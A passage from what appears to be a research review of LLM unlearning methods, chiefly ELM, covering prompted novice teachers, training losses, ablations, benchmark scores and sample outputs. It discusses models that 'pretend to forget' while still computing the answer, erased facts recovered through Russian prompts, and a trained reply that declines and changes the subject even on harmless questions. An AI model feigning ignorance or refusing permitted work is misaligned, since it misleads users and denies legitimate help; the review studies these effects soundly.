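Leaked knowledge makes a forecast more accurate, but an opinion has no right answer to check it against. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore invented a twin for each real item in a survey. The twin for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, was "Psyllyer humb". It resembles the real name and suggests the same kind of product, but the model can't have learned anything about it. Lee and colleagues discarded any invented name that one of the tested models claimed to recognise. A model playing someone who has heard of neither item should rate the two the same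 on average.

Five commercial models gave 145,560 ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. In the main condition, the prompt stated explicitly that the person had never heard of the item. When asked whether they knew it, the simulated people answered no to all 96 questions on each of two models. But they rated real items with a good record 0.324 points higher than the twins (95% interval 0.243 to 0.407). The difference was positive for all five models.

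For items with a bad record, the average difference was only 0.077 points because two opposite effects largely cancelled out. On questions about the documented hazard, such as the safety of household chemicals, the simulated people rated the real item 0.359 points below its twin. On less direct questions, such as those about buying from a company, they rated the real item 0.438 points above its twin. Both the item's reputation and the mere fact that it exists seem to leak into the ratings, depending on the question, though Lee and colleagues noticed this split only after seeing the results.

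The study has no human comparison. This matters because even a person who had never heard of psyllium husk might prefer it to Psyllyer humb, since "husk" is an ordinary English word. The invented names also carried hints. With no simulated person in the prompt, the twins of well-regarded items scored 0.791 points higher than the twins of badly regarded ones. Some of the 0.324 may therefore come from how the names look rather than from the model's knowledge.

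In a version where the prompt only described someone with little knowledge of the field, the simulated novice gave well-regarded real items an average rating of 3.89 and their twins 3.37. A simulated expert gave the real items 5.51. If the twins' rating represents true ignorance, the leak was about a quarter of the expert's advantage.

### When the information is in the prompt

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested whether models can imitate limited reading ability rather than limited knowledge. They used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The models had the text in front of them, so they did not have to suppress anything they remembered. They were prompted to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old and told that the student might not always be right. The 1,198 pupils in the comparison group got 68.7% of the questions right, and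 random guessing would have got 37.8%. The six prompted models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. In both the GPT and the Gemini pairs, the more capable model was less like a child.

Their remedy was to limit the information the model could use. The model first reads the text and lists at most four facts from it, then answers from that list without seeing the text again. This cut the difference between the models' average score and the pupils' from 0.269–0.298 to 0.031–0.129. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well as letting the model pick the important ones, so the improvement came from the limit itself. Asking a model to answer as a below-average student was unreliable, because one of the two models tested largely ignored the request.

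Simulated pupils can match the average score of real pupils without making the same mistakes. When Balog and Bakken flipped right answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched, the questions the simulated pupils missed had almost no relation to the ones real pupils found hard. Even with the four-fact limit, the correlation was at most 0.377, compared with 0.895 between two groups of real pupils.

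Other research on simulated learners reports similar problems. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls it "competence leakage" when a simulated learner shows knowledge it shouldn't have. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models prompted to reason as novices wrote longer, more coherent and more solution-focused responses than real learners, and that richer prompts made this worse. A longer, more vivid novice prompt may therefore not produce a more ignorant target.

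The experiment most like ELM's situation comes from role-play. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses scenes in which, for instance, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears in Spanish where somebody has hidden a mirror. The model playing the character sees the Spanish sentence and a record of the languages the character knows. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the rate at which replies named the twin's fact from the rate at which they named the scene's own. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear.

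Most of these models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could perceive. *CHARM* (2026), another role-play benchmark, likewise separates recognising a character's limits from keeping to them. On Zhang's test, the models mostly failed at keeping to them. Writing the line as the scene's author instead of in character made little difference (76 and 81 points, against 82 and 87 for role-play on the same questions). This fits Zhang's suggestion that models continue a scene from everything in it, as fiction usually does.

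ELM puts a model in a similar position by placing a novice prompt before a passage from the novels. Zhang stopped the leak completely by replacing what the character couldn't perceive with what it could still observe. ELM can't do this because it needs the model's predictions on that passage.

Yet the same study shows that a model can learn to keep such a boundary. Five of the six commercial models rarely leaked, with at most 9 points in any of the main conditions, and they still used permitted information in about 99% of replies. This success was fragile in some models. The leak in Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0 to 21 after several such changes together. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the leak grew from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 at 9 billion. Llama 3 8B, one of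 the models in ELM's experiments, is close to that upper size, but it belongs to another family, so Zhang's result may not carry over.

### A mixture of authors or a single assistant

Nearly all of these experiments used chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions and behave as assistants. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that this is the wrong kind of model for imitating people. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text by many different writers. Ideally, it first estimates who might be writing and then averages over what each of those people would write next:

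$$P(u \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\, P(u \mid c, z)$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $u$ is the continuation, and $z$ is the writer, including what the writer believes. Kang and colleagues use an integral because writers vary continuously. Instruction training replaces much of this variety of writers with one consistent voice.

On this view, a pretrained model should treat a novice prompt as evidence about who wrote the passage, and the passage itself can outweigh that evidence. A chat model is more likely to treat the prompt as an instruction to act ignorant, but the forecasting and survey results suggest that chat models only partly manage this, so neither kind of model is clearly the better teacher.

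Kang and colleagues also claim that pretrained models reproduce many false beliefs and wrong methods typical of real people, though usually less often than people do. If that's right, a pretrained teacher could supply plausible mistakes instead of arbitrary ones. They give no experiment for this claim, and they say that both pretrained and chat models struggle to "unknow" things. Their measurements compare model text with human text on three collections of dialogue, where pretrained models came much closer to human text than chat models did. This supports the view that a pretrained model simulates many writers, but it doesn't show that any of those writers is ignorant.

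### An answer that forms before "forgot"

A model that withholds a fact may still compute it internally. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, looked for this in Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained the models to reply "forgot" when the answer to a question is the word marked for forgetting at the start of the prompt. Asked where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model should reply "forgot" if "Paris" is marked, but "Paris" if "Japan" is marked. On new questions of the same type as in training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 replied "forgot" in 85% of the cases where it should have, and answered correctly in 80% of the others.

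Without this training, models told to disregard the information scored 0. They also scored 0 on the questions they were free to answer, so the prompt probably failed in some more basic way, and these scores are little evidence of whether the models can act ignorant.

Takashiro and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output head to the activations of earlier layers to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared near the end of the prompt whichever word was marked. "Forgot" appeared only at the last position, and only in the final layer. They conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

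This is an early result on small models, and the data don't fully support the conclusion. Takashiro and colleagues counted the layers in which the right answer was the top prediction. The averages were between 0.00 and 0.42 for models with 32 layers, so in most cases the answer wasn't the top prediction in any layer. But the lens can miss information that a layer stores in another form, so low counts don't show that the answer was absent.

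Takashiro and colleagues' task also calls for pretending, because the model can't tell whether "Paris" is the answer to forget until it has worked out that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. An ELM student has no marked word to compare with its answer, so its task doesn't force it to compute the fact first. The prompted teacher may be closer to Takashiro and colleagues' models, since if it avoids "Hermione" because the supposed author wouldn't know the name, it has to identify the name in some way.

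### What a leaky novice means for ELM

The forecasting, survey and role-play studies all measure how much knowledge remains in answers that should show none. But ELM uses the ratio between the novice's predictions and the expert's, so the two only need to differ in the right direction. The rest of this argument is inferred from the formula, and none of these studies tested it.

Suppose that the novice's predictions are a blend of truly ignorant predictions $P_{ign}$ and the expert's predictions $P_{-}$, with a leak of λ between 0 and 1:

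$$P_{+}(v) \propto P_{ign}(v)^{1-\lambda}\, P_{-}(v)^{\lambda}$$

Dividing by the expert's predictions and raising the result to the erasure strength η gives

$$\left(\frac{P_{+}(v)}{P_{-}(v)}\right)^{\eta} \propto \left(\frac{P_{ign}(v)}{P_{-}(v)}\right)^{\eta(1-\lambda)}$$

A leak of this kind only weakens the erasure. If half of the expert's knowledge leaks into the novice, ELM behaves as it would with a perfect novice and half the η, so doubling η compensates for the leak. This may be another reason ELM needs such a large η.

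The Harry Potter example shows how the method differs from plain copying. Suppose the novice prompt works badly and lowers the probability of "Hermione" only from 0.70 to 0.65, while the original and expert predictions stay as before.

| Distribution | Hermione | his | Sarah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky novice, copied directly | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| ELM target with the same novice, η = 2 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
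| ELM target with the same novice, η = 3 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

A student trained to copy this novice still names Hermione about two times in three. Any method that copies a single prompted teacher, including the later method DUET, has this problem unless its prompt hides the knowledge better. ELM uses the same poor novice but makes Hermione less likely than the other names.

The protection depends on the leak being even across facts, but the evidence suggests it varies by topic. The date instruction closed nearly all of the gap for business questions but only a third of it for politics. If leaks vary like this within a forget set, a single η is too weak for the best-known facts or too strong for obscure ones.

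Leaked knowledge doesn't always make the novice's answers fall between ignorance and expertise, either. Simulated people in Lee and colleagues' survey rated companies with a bad record higher than invented ones, presumably because the names seemed familiar, though the record should have lowered the rating. The blend in the formula can't describe this case.

A novice that made its mistakes on the wrong questions would be a more serious problem. Balog and Bakken's random errors gave the right average score but had almost no relation to what pupils found hard. If a novice prompt mainly made a model less accurate in general, the ratio would mostly reflect that loss of accuracy. Studies that report only how much knowledge a model leaks can't rule this out.

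TOFU's invented authors would allow a direct test of how well prompting imitates real ignorance. A researcher could train one copy of a model on the authors' biographies and leave another copy untrained on them, then check whether the trained copy's novice-to-expert ratios favour the same tokens that are more likely under the untrained copy.

ELM needs a passable novice before unlearning begins, whereas educational researchers have started using unlearning to create one. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to give human students a novice to teach. The concern is that if the simulated pupil stays too competent, the students will stop explaining and accept its answers.

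## How ELM is trained, and what the trained models write

ELM's target gives a probability to every possible next token in a text about the erased subject. To make a student model follow it, Gandikota and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{erase} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{retain} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{fluency}$$

The erase loss pulls the student's predictions toward the target, and the retain loss keeps them close to the original model's predictions on other texts. The fluency loss trains the student on passages that the original model writes while following the target.

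### Erasing and retaining

For biology, Gandikota and colleagues took 5,000 texts from WMDP's forget set. For computer security they took 1,000, and for Harry Potter 3,000 excerpts from the novels. They cut each one to at most 700 characters. The frozen teacher reads a text three times: without a prefix, after the novice prompt, and after the expert prompt, which begins "You are an expert in" and goes on with keywords for the subject. Each reading gives a prediction at every position, so three readings of a 150-token passage are enough for 150 targets. The student then reads the passage without any prefix, and the loss measures how far its predictions are from the targets:

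$$\mathcal{L}_{erase} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{forget}}\left[\mathrm{CE}(P_{target}, P_{student})\right]$$

The student is the original model plus an adapter. Switching the adapter off leaves the teacher, so one copy of the model in memory can serve as both.

The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the teacher's ordinary prediction on a text from the retain set. A low-rank adapter normally starts out with no effect, so at the first step the student and the teacher agree and the retain loss is already at its minimum. It affects training only after the erase loss has started to change the student's predictions on retain texts. The retain loss also protects only what those texts cover. Gandikota and colleagues say they want to preserve related but safe concepts, yet they describe the retain data as unrelated text, and this difference matters a lot for a subject like virology.

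### The fluency loss and the change of subject

Under the erase loss, the student's input is always a real passage, even if its own predictions have become strange. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own output, where one odd token can lead to another. The fluency loss trains it to continue from text of this kind.

The teacher first writes a continuation to a prompt from the forget set, choosing each token according to the target formula. This is slow, because every new token needs its own set of three predictions. The student then reads the prompt and the continuation, and training pulls its prediction for each generated token toward the target at that position:

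$$\mathcal{L}_{fluency} = \mathbb{E}_{X_p \in D_{forget}}\left[\sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathrm{CE}\big(P_{target}(\cdot \mid X_p, x_{1:t-1}),\, P_{student}(\cdot \mid X_p, x_{1:t-1})\big)\right]$$

Here $X_p$ is the prompt and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens that the teacher wrote.

Gandikota and colleagues insert a stock reply after the prompt, and the teacher continues from there. The reply, whose wording varies, describes the concept as harmful and in one version continues, "Let's change the topic to something more fun and interesting". This is meant to make the model respond consistently whenever the erased concept comes up.

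The inserted sentence fits poorly with the aim of seamlessness. A model has to recognise a topic to call it harmful, so a model that does this and then moves on is declining to answer rather than showing ignorance. Gandikota and colleagues describe the reply as an additional step that makes the model acknowledge the concept, and they say that other researchers can change it by changing the prompts.

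It isn't clear how the student learns to write the inserted sentence. As the method is described, the loss covers only the tokens that the teacher generates after that sentence. But several of the published samples contain a version of it, so either the loss also covers the inserted sentence or the teacher often repeats it in its continuation.

### A small change in four layers

Gandikota and colleagues put the adapters in early layers because previous research had found much of a model's factual knowledge there, and because later layers worked less well in their tests. The adapter's rank made no clear difference. They used rank 4 and layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers. If every attention and feed-forward matrix in those four layers gets an adapter, training changes about 1.3 million parameters, equal to roughly 0.02% of the model's size.

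The researchers also tested the model at intermediate points during training. Accuracy on the WMDP questions dropped suddenly about halfway through and then declined slowly. Biology took longer to erase than computer security. They suggest this may be because the model knew more biology to begin with.

### What each loss contributes

Gandikota and colleagues repeated the training on Zephyr-7B, leaving out one loss at a time. They also tried replacing the erase target with random numbers and the teacher's continuations with random excerpts from Wikitext.

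| Training on Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench | R-PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| Random erase targets | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
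| Random fluency text | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Both random | 51.3 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Without the erase loss, the model answered multiple-choice biology questions as well as it had before training, even though the fluency loss is built from the same novice and expert prompts. Training did change how it wrote about the subject, with R-PPL falling from 6.0 to 2.7, so anyone who judged the model by its prose alone could have misjudged what it knew.

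The run without the retain loss shows the opposite problem. The model scored 24.3% on biology, but its MMLU score also fell to 23.6%, and neither is better than guessing. On its own, the erase loss removes the model's general knowledge along with the targeted knowledge. The training texts are all about biology and computer security, but changing the early layers affects how the model processes every text.

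Dropping the fluency loss gave slightly lower WMDP scores than the full method, so including it reduces erasure by about two points in biology. But the published sample from the run without it is just rows of dots. One would expect this output if the same token had the highest novice-to-expert ratio almost everywhere, as can happen at an erasure strength of 500, though one sample isn't enough to tell.

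The runs with random erase targets test whether the novice and expert prompts matter. In biology they clearly do, because random targets left the score at 57.9%. In computer security, random targets lowered the score to 28.7%, nearly as low as ELM's 27.2%, with slightly better MMLU and the same R-PPL. The benefit of the prompts there was readable text, judging by a comparison of samples. No run in the table uses the novice prompt alone, so the table doesn't show how much the expert prompt contributes.

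The July 2025 revision adds two much larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3 70B, and Gandikota and colleagues found that larger models didn't need the fluency loss. This may be because a larger model returns to coherent prose more easily after an odd token, or because it writes more articulately when imitating a novice, so that the novice-to-expert ratio contains less clumsy writing for the student to copy. Outsiders can't easily check this on the original weights because baulab's *ELM* (2024), the group's collection of trained models on the sharing site Hugging Face, has only four models, none with more than eight billion parameters.

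### Scores before and after

Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with RMU and RepNoise on Zephyr-7B. RMU steers activations toward a random vector, and they used the model its developers had released. RepNoise combines gradient ascent with training that makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise. They trained RepNoise themselves and searched twice for good settings, because no run in the first search lowered WMDP scores much without ruining MMLU scores.

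| Model | Method | Biology | Cyber | R-PPL | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 7.3 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 24.8 | 57.5 | 7.2 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 25.0 | 53.3 | 6.6 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 56.6 | 7.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 67.6 | 44.3 | 10.5 | 59.7 | 3.2 |
| | ELM | 28.7 | 26.4 | 15.3 | 55.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 3.6 | 63.7 | 7.8 |
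| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 7.4 | 61.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 9.1 | 62.1 | 5.6 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 4.5 | 57.2 | 4.8 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU erase equally well, and RMU keeps slightly more general ability, but ELM produces better text. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) supports RMU's poor score for text quality, describing an RMU-trained Zephyr-7B's answers to prompts about erased subjects as semi-coherent, heavily garbled fragments.

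Gandikota and colleagues call ELM's WMDP scores near-random, which is fair but not exact. The model scored 29.7% on the biology test, or about 378 of 1,273 questions, while guessing would get about 318 right. The difference of 60 is about four standard deviations, so the model does better than guessing. But a real novice could also rule out some wrong answers, so the higher score doesn't prove that any hazardous knowledge survived.

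Erasure lowered MMLU scores more in the models without chat training. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B lost 4.3 and 4.9 points, while the chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, lost 1.9 and 2.1. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the settings came from a search on Zephyr-7B and may suit chat models better.

ELM did less well on Harry Potter. Gandikota and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions written by other researchers, expanding each from two options to four. They used the chat version of Llama 2 7B to compare ELM with WhoIsHarryPotter (WHP), a model that Eldan and Russinovich trained in 2023 to forget the novels.

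| Measure | Original | ELM | WHP | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter questions | 66.4 | 38.3 | 58.6 | 51.0 |
| MMLU | 47.0 | 45.3 | 43.1 | 44.2 |
| R-PPL | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

A score of 38.3% is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Suppose each model answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. The original model's 66.4% then implies that it could answer about 55% of the questions without guessing, and the ELM-trained model's 38.3% implies about 18%. For Zephyr-7B on the biology questions, the same calculation gives a fall from 53% to 6%. By this estimate, ELM removed about two-thirds of the measured Potter knowledge and nearly nine-tenths of the biology knowledge.

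ELM still erased much more of the novels than the other two methods. The comparison with RMU is weak, though, and Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for settings might have improved RMU's results. They also trained RMU on a different collection of Potter texts, because it did much worse on the one they used for ELM.

### Why a low R-PPL shows neither sense nor ignorance

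ELM's R-PPL of 10.9 on Zephyr-7B means that the next-token predictions of the second model, which scores the text, were on average as uncertain as a choice among about 11 equally likely tokens. For RMU, the figure was about 25. Reading the outputs confirms this large difference, but the measure gives strange results in other cases.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, R-PPL is 7.4 for ELM and 3.0 for RMU. RMU looks far more fluent, but it also erased far less on that model, so it had little effect on the model's writing. On plain Llama 3 8B, ELM cut R-PPL from 9.1 to 4.5. Taken at face value, the lower score means the model wrote more fluently about biology and computer security after ELM erased them, although its MT-Bench grade fell from 5.6 to 4.8.

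The ablations contain clearer examples. With random erase targets, Zephyr-7B answered a question about two families of viruses with bits of a web page and a garbled repetition of the question. Its R-PPL was 10.9, the same as ELM's. With both targets random, it repeated the non-word "crefactor" with rising numbers in between, and its R-PPL was 9.5, better than ELM's.

Repetition does well because it is easy to predict. Take a text of 500 tokens in which the first 20 are nonsense, each with a probability of only 1% according to the second model. The other 480 repeat them, and since the pattern is now obvious, each gets 90%. The average surprise is then

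$$\frac{20 \times 4.61 + 480 \times 0.105}{500} \approx 0.285$$

and the R-PPL is $e^{0.285} \approx 1.3$, far below that of any sensible answer in the tables.

Other researchers measure fluency in a way that catches this. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) averages the entropy of the two-word and three-word sequences in a text:

$$-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$$

Here $f(k)$ is the share of all such sequences in the text that are sequence $k$. A text that repeats the same four words over and over has only four different word pairs, which gives 2 bits. A text with 100 word pairs, all different, scores 6.6 bits. But a random list of words would also score 6.6, though its R-PPL score would be very poor. Each measure detects a problem that the other doesn't, so using both would be better than using either alone. Neither depends on the question that the text is supposed to answer.

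R-PPL can even penalize ignorance, because the second model has knowledge of the subject and tends to give correct answers a higher probability. Suppose a student writes a 20-token sentence that names Harry's best friends as Ron and Sarah. A second model trained on the novels might give "Hermione" a probability of 0.98 and "Sarah" 0.01. With all other tokens unchanged, the wrong name raises the sentence's perplexity by about 26%. This may be part of the reason why the run without the erase loss, which kept all its biology knowledge, had the lowest R-PPL in the ablation.

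The second model, Llama 3.1 8B, is also closely related to two of the models whose text it scores. It probably assigns lower perplexity to text from other Llama 3 models than to text from Zephyr or Mistral. R-PPL is therefore safer for comparing methods on one model than for comparing models.

### What the samples show

Gandikota and colleagues published a few complete answers, which are more informative about innocence and seamlessness than the averages are. One question was about the role of a viral protein in cancer. The ELM model's answer suggested a more carefree topic, computer viruses, followed by the question "does the novice writer really not know" about a connection between the virus and its mutations. The answer described the virus as having become a kind of computer virus, included a complaint that "he" kept returning to frivolous subjects, and ended with television and a video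 game.

This is grammatical, lively and false, but a novice wouldn't write it, because it discusses a novice from the outside. The word "novice" probably comes from the prompt. Language models tend to repeat words they have just read, so a prompt containing "novice" makes the word more likely, and ELM's ratio then rewards it. In this sample, the student seems to have learned some of the prompt's wording as well as the ignorance the prompt was meant to produce.

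A question about an infection that can return after treatment led to a first-person ramble about herpes, alcoholism and debt. Of all the samples, this one reads most like a layperson's answer, because it stays on the subject of things that come back and mentions something ordinary people know, that herpes can lie dormant for years.

When asked about a technique in virus genetics, the model listed inspirational quotations and guessed at their sources, with remarks like "maybe it was someone else". Training taught the model to talk like an uninformed person, but here it expressed uncertainty about a subject unrelated to the question.

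The computer-security sample is about Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing whether systems can be broken into. The model writes that it is changing the subject "from this hazardous topic to a more pleasant conversation", then presents itself as an aspiring coder without a single working line of code. It gets a basic rule of programming wrong. But it also writes about learning "ruby and metasploit" together. The question didn't mention Ruby, the programming language Metasploit is written in. The answer therefore fails the strict standard of innocence, because a person who had never heard of the tool couldn't have connected it with Ruby.

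The trained model's answers to ordinary questions look normal. It gives a usable recipe for chocolate cake and sensible advice on teaching a biology class, and both answers begin almost identically to the original model's. It names both moons of Mars, but gives the distance for Phobos as 9,376 miles instead of 9,376 kilometres and contradicts itself a sentence later. One such error is not evidence of damage, since models of this size make such mistakes anyway.

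Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM's outputs lack meaningful content or relevance "in a few cases", but the samples they chose to print suggest that such cases are common on the erased subjects. The prose is readable, unlike RMU's output on Zephyr-7B. However, most of the answers change the subject, either openly or by drifting, so someone chatting with the model would quickly notice that something was wrong.

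### How other researchers grade the text

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares ELM and RMU, on two other models, with its own method, which suppresses selected features in a model's activations. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 100 prompts for each subject, some on general topics such as genetics and encryption and others closer to the erased knowledge, such as infection and malware. Claude also graded the fluency of each answer as 0, 1 or 2.

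| Model and subject | Original | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 1.24 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biology | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cyber | 1.27 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, cyber | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

ELM beats RMU in computer security but does much worse in biology. Grades are whole numbers, so an average of 0.25 means at least three-quarters of the answers got zero. The biology result contradicts the R-PPL scores for Zephyr-7B, by which ELM's text looks much better than RMU's.

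Part of the difference may come from training, as Ashuach and colleagues may not have found good settings for ELM. It left biology accuracy at 41.4% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 33.3% in Gandikota and colleagues' results on the similar Llama 3 8B. The grading also differs, because a language model that reads the whole answer can mark down an abrupt change of subject, which may barely affect R-PPL. Ashuach and colleagues have an interest in their own method's success, and that method also trains on sentences written by Claude, the model that does the grading. Neither point would favour RMU over ELM, so the comparison between those two is more trustworthy.

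*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models write more coherently after its own method, PISCES, than after ELM or the other methods it tested. But those tests used a concept's Wikipedia entry as the forget set. The original ELM experiments used thousands of texts, and a single article may be too little for ELM.

Ashuach and colleagues also criticise ELM for changing the subject even when a question is harmless. The advice on teaching biology shows that it doesn't always do so, but that question is far from anything hazardous. Multiple-choice scores better measure the damage to harmless knowledge close to the erased subject. On high-school and college biology, ELM reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 76.8% to 62.2%, while RMU reduced it to 67.8%. ELM also did worse than RMU on harmless neighbouring questions in the other three comparisons,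 though the gap in computer science on Llama 3.1 8B was only two points, or two answers on a test of about 100 questions.

Gandikota and colleagues found that ELM and RMU did about equal harm to Zephyr-7B's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. They list this harm among ELM's limits and leave open whether the method can cleanly remove a concept that is closely related to others. The inserted reply may make the problem worse, because it trains the student to change the subject whenever a text resembles the forget set, and even a harmless question about how the body fights a virus resembles it.

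## Other targets built from the model's own predictions

ELM gets its target from one model under two prompts, but other methods also make a model predict as if it were uninformed. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) changes the names in the text, and *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages over many such changes. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) instructs the teacher to act as if it does not know the subject. *CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the student write an answer and has the teacher correct it token by token. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) uses two small, separately trained models to change the original model's predictions.

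| Method | What makes the teacher look uninformed | What its predictions show | What the student matches | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | Generic names, and a penalty on tokens that further training on the books favours | Invention | The top token at each position | The novels and texts about them |
| Averaged name changes | The names of 20 other people | Uncertainty | All probabilities at each position | Wikipedia pages |
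| DUET | An instruction | Feigned ignorance or refusal | The 1,000 highest logits for the first answer token | Questions without answers |
| CUSE | An instruction and a prescribed reply | Refusal | All probabilities at each token of the student's answer | Images and questions |
| Divergence Decoding | The ratio between two small models | Ignorance | All probabilities at each position | The forget set |

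### Changing the names in the books

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to know what a model that had never trained on the Harry Potter novels would have predicted for every token in them. They estimated this "generic prediction" in two ways and combined the estimates.

One way relies on the fact that it is easy to teach a model more about the books. They trained a copy of Llama 2 7B further on the novels, until it brought up Harry Potter at the slightest hint. Given only "His best friends were", this reinforced copy continued with Ron and Hermione. Tokens whose logits went up are probably tied to the books, so the formula lowers them:

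$$v_{generic} = v_{base} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{reinforced} - v_{base})$$

Each $v$ is a list of logits, one per token in the vocabulary. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so tokens that became less likely keep their original logits. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5.

The reinforced copy corresponds to ELM's expert prompt, and α to η. But extra training changes little where the model already gives the answer a high probability. Suppose the original model gives "Hermione", "his" and "Sarah" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the reinforced copy gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If we use log-probabilities as the logits and set α to 5, the formula multiplies the probability of "Hermione" by (0.70/0.80)⁵, or about 0.51, and leaves the others alone. Normalising gives 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, so "Hermione" is still the most likely. (The result also depends on an arbitrary choice, since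 adding a constant to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but can change which differences are positive.) Eldan and Russinovich ran into this problem when they used the formula alone, which failed on simple prompts such as one about Harry's best friends.

So they also had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the novels and suggest generic substitutes, about 1,500 in all. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Harry became "Jon". They ran the original model on each passage with these substitutes and used its predictions in place of $v_{base}$ in the formula. They then trained the student on the unaltered passage, with the single highest-scoring token as the target.

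This target counts as self-derived because its logits come from the original model and a copy trained further on the books. No model trained without the books is used. GPT-4 supplies only the dictionary, though Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that it may have drawn on knowledge of the novels to do so.

Replacing names can make the target contradict the preceding text. After "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is", the target would be "Jon", and a student trained on such targets mixes up the characters. Eldan and Russinovich therefore left repeated names out of the loss and lowered the probability of substitutes for names that had already appeared.

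Training took about one GPU-hour. A score for how much the model's continuations revealed about the Harry Potter books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell only from 74.4% to 72.4%. The trained model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. The teacher had predicted text about some other boy, and the student learned to produce false details with the same confidence.

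Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools, and judged that none went beyond what is on Wikipedia. They released the model so that others could test it. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily brought out facts about the characters. The published answers also stay at encyclopedia level, but they show that the knowledge remained accessible in another language. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) is subtitled "Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported". The model also kept most of its score on the multiple-choice test by Gandikota and colleagues, which also suggests that the knowledge was not fully removed.

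### Averaging over other people's lives

Liu and colleagues wanted to remove one person from a model while keeping everything else on that person's Wikipedia page. A model that forgets the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach should no longer connect him with Rantzau, his birthplace, but should still know that Rantzau is in Holstein. Replacing only the person's name suits this aim because the other names stay in the text.

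Their justification comes from causal inference. The facts of Wattenbach's life, $E$, influence both the text about him so far, $X$, and the words that come next, $Y$. To find what the text alone would suggest, one averages over all the lives he might have led:

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_e P(Y \mid X = x, E = e)\,P(E = e)$$

The notation $do(X = x)$ means that we set the text ourselves, so the text is no evidence about which life Wattenbach led. The model has facts only about his real life, so Liu and colleagues substitute the lives of other people. They replace "Wilhelm Wattenbach" with another name, such as "Paul Marston", and add an instruction to use facts about Marston. They then move any probability the model gives Marston's name back to Wattenbach's, which keeps the student from switching to another person mid-text, as Eldan and Russinovich's model sometimes did. They repeat this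 with 20 names, average the predictions and train the student to match the average at every position in the text.

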